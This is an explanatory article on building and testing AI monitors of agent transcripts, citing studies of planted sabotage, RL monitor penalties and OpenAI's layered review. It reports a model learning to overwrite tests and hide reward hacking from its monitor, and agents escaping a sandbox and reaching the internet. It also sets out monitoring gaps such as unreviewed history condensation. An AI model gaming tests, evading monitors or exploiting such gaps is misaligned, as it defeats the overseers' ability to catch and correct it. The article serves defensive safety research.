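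More chunks also mean more chances of a false alarm. A HackBench transcript of median length, with 264 commands and as many outputs, would make 27 chunks of 20 messages. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the reviewer would flag 24% of clean transcripts. Reducing that to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.2% per chunk.

A chunk can also lack the evidence that makes a command suspicious. In the date-parser example, a reviewer has no reason to object if it sees the report of ten passing tests but not the edited test set-up or the error on a leap day. Selective reporting is even harder to detect, because the results the agent left out may be spread across five chunks. One solution is for the reviewer to take notes on each chunk, then read all the notes together with the original task. The notes would have to include facts that seem innocent at the time,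 such as every test result.

### Making length part of training

Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on real transcripts of about 65,000 tokens with a one-line attack inserted. The model became much better at finding similar one-line attacks, but its improvement on the padded firewall cases was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect the model had mostly learned to notice commands that look out of place. Training on invented business records, such as a spending log with rules about who needs approval, made the model slightly better at detecting one-line attacks but worse on the firewall cases.

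Long transcripts therefore also need varied, realistic plants. Adding length is easy. In the date-parser example, a developer could put 300 commands of harmless earlier work before command 1 and 100 commands of later work after command 8. The plant becomes command 304, and a program can correct the label by adding 300. The matching version with a harmless edit needs the same padding, since otherwise a reviewer could use length to tell which transcript contains the plant. The plant's position should vary between transcripts, with many plants in the middle, where reviewers do worst.

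The padding has to be clean, which is hard to ensure. If a developer makes each long "clean" transcript by joining ten presumed-clean ones, then at METR's error rate of 6%, about 46% of the long transcripts (1 − 0.94¹⁰) would contain unnoticed misbehaviour and so have the wrong label. People could check a small stock of padding and reuse it, but a reviewer that often sees the same padding may learn to skip it and find the plant by elimination. The developer therefore needs a fairly large stock or has to keep replacing it.

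Padding around a plant also leaves the edited test set-up, the leap-day error and the false report within a few commands of one another. To teach a reviewer to connect distant evidence, the developer needs transcripts in which the agent edits the test set-up early, does a long stretch of real work on the same project, and reports the false result hundreds of commands later. The injector must then check many more outputs for consistency.

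Compute is another obstacle. Eight reviews of an 800,000-token transcript require reading 6.4 million tokens, and that compute is wasted if all eight miss the planted misbehaviour. It makes sense to start with short transcripts and add longer ones as the reviewer improves, while keeping some short ones in the mix.

### Sabotage that experts miss

Disabling a firewall is easy to recognise as suspicious once a reviewer looks at the right command, but some sabotage stays hidden even from experts who can read the whole record. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

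An expert human researcher played a capable AI saboteur. The researcher ran ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them while trying to change their main conclusions. This produced ten honest and twelve sabotaged research records, each with the logged commands, file changes, code, results and a final report.

The sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws. Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 as major, because they would badly distort the main result unless corrected, and 16 as minor. In one experiment, the researcher tried to install a hidden behaviour in a model but deliberately ignored an option to write the beginning of the model's answers. This made the attempt fail and produced a false negative. A minor flaw in the same experiment was training on 10,000 examples instead of the 20,000 used in the honest version.

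Twenty-five people with varying experience of machine learning carried out 104 audits of the records. They knew that half of the records they might see were sabotaged. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, two reports by an AI auditor, and unlimited compute to rerun code or try new experiments. AI auditors worked from the same records but didn't get the reports and couldn't run experiments.

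| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Score with half credit for partial answers | Same score with two audits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.59 | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% | 33% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% | 37% | 46% |

The human auditors' AUROC is not clearly better than guessing, since its 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77. When auditors flagged every record they gave at least a 54% chance of sabotage, they caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. With a 30% threshold, they caught 82% but wrongly flagged 73%. If one record in 100 were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flags at the higher threshold would be right.

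The two AI models probably did better than the people at identifying flaws, though with only ten experiments the intervals for the differences include zero. The last column also assumes that someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from both reports, which is difficult because auditors often give their correct answers low confidence.

Auditors could find one major flaw and miss others. In one record, four of five human auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth identified part of it, but none found the other two major flaws. A reviewer trained only on its verdict would get full reward for finding just one of the three. An alignment team relying on that review would correct the one flaw and might still trust a false conclusion.

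The saboteur also had some idea of which sabotage would be hard to find. After finishing each record, the researcher rated how easy the sabotage would be to detect. No human or AI auditor even partly identified any flaw in the three records rated hardest to detect, though two of these were so similar that Shenoy and colleagues counted them as one. Auditors were still somewhat suspicious of these records, so a reviewer may be able to give a useful warning without being able to explain it.

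### Labels that only the saboteur can provide

Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed entirely by every human auditor. Thirteen flaws, five of them major, were not fully identified in any human or AI audit. Shenoy and colleagues could count these misses only because the researcher had written down each flaw and its intended effect.

If the labels had come from the auditors' findings, they would have omitted the 16 flaws, and a reviewer in training would have lost reward for correctly identifying one. More audits would find some of the missing flaws, but nobody could tell how many remained.

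Replay doesn't solve this problem, because a badly designed experiment runs without errors and gives the same misleading result when it is run again. A counterfactual run could expose the flaw, but only if somebody already knows what to change. Surprising results aren't much of a guide either, because honest experiments can easily produce them. Before six of the honest experiments, three or four researchers predicted the answers to the main questions, and only 40% of their predictions were fully correct. A sabotaged experiment can also give the result people expected.

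Whoever plants a flaw that nobody else can find therefore has to label it when they plant it. They should record what they changed, how the change is supposed to mislead, and what would correct it. Their notes can be wrong about the flaw's effect, so the developer can then run the experiment with and without the correction to see whether the flaw worked as intended.

Shenoy and colleagues let the researcher see the honest results before sabotaging an experiment, and compared the sabotage with plans made before the honest run. Of ten sabotaged records with such plans, seven contained new major flaws, and three used none of the planned ideas. An injector that edits a finished transcript also has the honest results, so it may make better plants than one that has to choose its misbehaviour before the work begins. A real saboteur might have less information, so these plants could also be harder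 to find than real sabotage.

Scoring the reviewer becomes harder, however. If the flaw is a technique that the researcher chose not to use, the transcript contains no command for the reviewer to name. Shenoy and colleagues gave full credit when a diagnosis was precise enough that the auditor's proposed fix would solve the problem. Someone has to judge whether it would, so comparing the answer with a label is no longer enough to set the reward. As with CriticGPT, judges should be more consistent if they know the right answer. A program could instead apply the proposed fix, rerun the experiment and compare the conclusion with the honest one, but this might take as much compute as the original research.

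Twelve records by one person are also far too few to train a reviewer, and they reflect that person's ideas about sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues think current AI models may make it feasible to produce many more. The models would have to invent the flaws as well as insert them, and it would be hard to check the quality of planted flaws that most people can't find.

### When the agent trains against the reviewer

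The agents in these tests didn't react to the reviewer. In training, a developer may want agents to react, and may subtract reward whenever the reviewer flags an attempt. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests how well such penalties work.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. Nobody prompted the model to cheat, but it learned to do so when there was no penalty. They then added a reviewer to the training, either a classifier that reads the model's internal activity or the much larger Qwen3 235B, which reads the model's answers. They set each reviewer's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on validation examples, and repeated every experiment ten times with the problems in a different order each time.

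Most of the runs with a reviewer still ended in reward hacking. The model learned to avoid detection and remained far worse at solving the problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole. The reviewers' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training.

Wong and colleagues compared these reviewers with simulated ones that knew the right answer but sometimes gave the wrong verdict at random. Simulated reviewers with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones at preventing reward hacking and preserving honest performance, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. Unlike random mistakes, the real reviewers' mistakes followed a pattern, so the model could learn to benefit from them.

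A 90% accurate simulated reviewer works because honest attempts receive more reward on average than attempts to cheat. The average reward was about 1.25 for an honest attempt and 0.8 for an attempt to cheat, even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems and the reviewer wrongly penalised some correct solutions. The simulated reviewer's accuracy stays the same throughout training, so honest attempts continue to receive more reward. A real reviewer's accuracy can fall until cheating receives more.

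Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also gave the model more chances to learn to avoid detection. More capable AI reviewers lost less accuracy during training, while extra reasoning helped one reviewer and hurt another. Including easier problems reduced hacking, presumably because honest work then earned reward more often. Wong and colleagues used these findings to design better penalties for two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing biographies, and some of these penalties kept misbehaviour at the level it had before training.

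The model was small, wrote its answers without visible reasoning, and didn't work through long tasks as an agent does. A more capable agent might behave differently, but it would have the same incentive if a reviewer's flags lowered its reward.

### Why a fixed set of plants goes stale

A fixed set of planted transcripts covers the misbehaviour that was common, or that somebody thought of, when the developer made the set. If agents train against the reviewer, the misbehaviour it catches becomes rarer, and the misbehaviour it misses makes up more of what remains. These invented figures show how the reviewer's results can get worse even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

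| | Cases of type A (90% caught) | Cases of type B (20% caught) | Caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's training | 80 | 20 | 76 |
| After the agent's training | 10 | 90 | 27 |

The reviewer would still catch 76% of the original plants in a test. Further training on those plants would mostly improve its detection of type A, which has nearly disappeared.

Planted misbehaviour can become outdated even if no agent trains against the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool outputs and invented data. A stronger reviewer may likewise notice signs of editing that an older one missed, so plants that passed an earlier check for such signs need checking again. Agents' tools and working habits also change,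 and a reviewer trained only on last year's transcripts may flag harmless new habits as suspicious.

To renew the set, the developer needs recent transcripts from the current agent, an injector capable enough to imitate that agent, and new types of misbehaviour. Trained injectors can plant misbehaviour that is harder to catch, but they adapt to the reviewer and not to the agent. Ideas for new types have to come from recorded incidents, from people or models that look for gaps in the reviewer, and from audits of a random sample of transcripts that the reviewer passed.

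Wong and colleagues' results suggest that recent examples from the same setting help train a reviewer. They trained a classifier on answers from three earlier runs of the programming task in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with the classifier as the reviewer, no reward hacking broke out. The classifier also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, though it became somewhat worse at recognising cheating during them. Fresh planted examples therefore help for a while, but the developer has to keep measuring how well the reviewer recognises cheating.

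The old plants remain useful. Keeping some in training helps prevent the reviewer from forgetting what it learned, and an unchanged test set lets the developer compare versions of the reviewer. A separate test set should contain only recent cases. If a reviewer's results hold steady on the old test set but fall on the new one, its training data is probably out of date.

### OpenAI's layered review

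Companies already use reviewers at a scale where all these problems matter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a four-layer system in which later layers use more compute on fewer cases.

| Layer | Who or what does the checking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small classifiers | The agent's internal activity |
| 1 | An AI reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
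| 2 | Investigating agents | The agent's available history, plus code they can run in a sandbox |
| 3 | Automated investigation for sensitive work | Network logs and other records from outside the transcript |

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that layer 0 doesn't flag to layer 1. This gives the company a chance to discover misbehaviour that the classifiers can't recognise, provided layer 1 recognises it. Activity from the most advanced training runs and from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skips layer 0 and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

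That reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum gap of 30 minutes between checks. Frequent checks leave the reviewer less to read each time, and the investigating agents can go back through the longer history if something looks wrong.

An earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system had serious gaps on long runs. Diario TI's news report *OpenAI* summarises an outside test of the system by METR and Redwood Research in July and August 2026. About 10% of the Codex activity that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system didn't check the points where agents condensed their history. The reviewer also started only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could go unreviewed indefinitely. OpenAI says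 it has fixed most of the problems, but the outside testers did not assess the expanded system.

OpenAI tests its reviewers on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. In one test, it replayed the behaviour of agents that had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The misalignment monitors had been switched off for that evaluation. In the replay, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well it would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

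A live case in September is more informative. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. But one success doesn't show how many similar cases the system missed.

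OpenAI deliberately avoids the kind of penalty that Wong and colleagues tested. When a reviewer flags an attempt during training, the attempt keeps its reward and stays in the training data, so the agent has no direct incentive to hide misbehaviour from the reviewer. However, training may keep rewarding the misbehaviour until somebody repairs the task or its scoring. Unlike a penalty, a repair can reduce what the agent gains by cheating even when the reviewer would have missed it.

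False alarms still limit what the company does with the flags. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake a person at any hour. For most other work, alerts go out only during office hours, and the company has switched them off for internal use of Codex. A reviewer with fewer false alarms would let people respond to more of the misbehaviour the system already detects.

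### What companies report

Diario TI notes that OpenAI didn't publish the reviewers' detection rates. OpenAI says reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol. Without the rates or details of the planted cases, outsiders can't tell whether the best reviewer is good enough.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about reviewing their internal agents' work after it is done. Both companies test their reviewers with synthetic attacks, transcripts built to contain harmful actions. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its reviewer flags these transcripts, but not how many of them then pass the later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its reviewer flagged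 every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's ability if employees notice only obvious cases, and the auditors in Redwood's study missed most of the planted flaws even when looking for them.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' work that they monitor in each setting, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the human escalates, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The stages have to be measured together because the losses compound. If an AI reviewer flags 90% of synthetic attacks, later filters pass on 70% of those, and people escalate 60% of the attacks that reach them, 38% of the attacks lead to a response. If the company monitors 80% of its agents' work, and attacks are equally likely in the unmonitored work, the figure falls to 30%.

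GovAI also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that companies fear, because detection rates are otherwise not very informative. Nobody has a collection of successful real attacks for comparison, so a company can't show the resemblance directly. It could describe who or what created the attacks, which agent's transcripts they came from, how long those transcripts are, and when it last renewed the attacks. It could also report detection rates separately for short and long transcripts and for obvious and expert sabotage, because a high overall rate may come almost entirely from short transcripts with obvious attacks.
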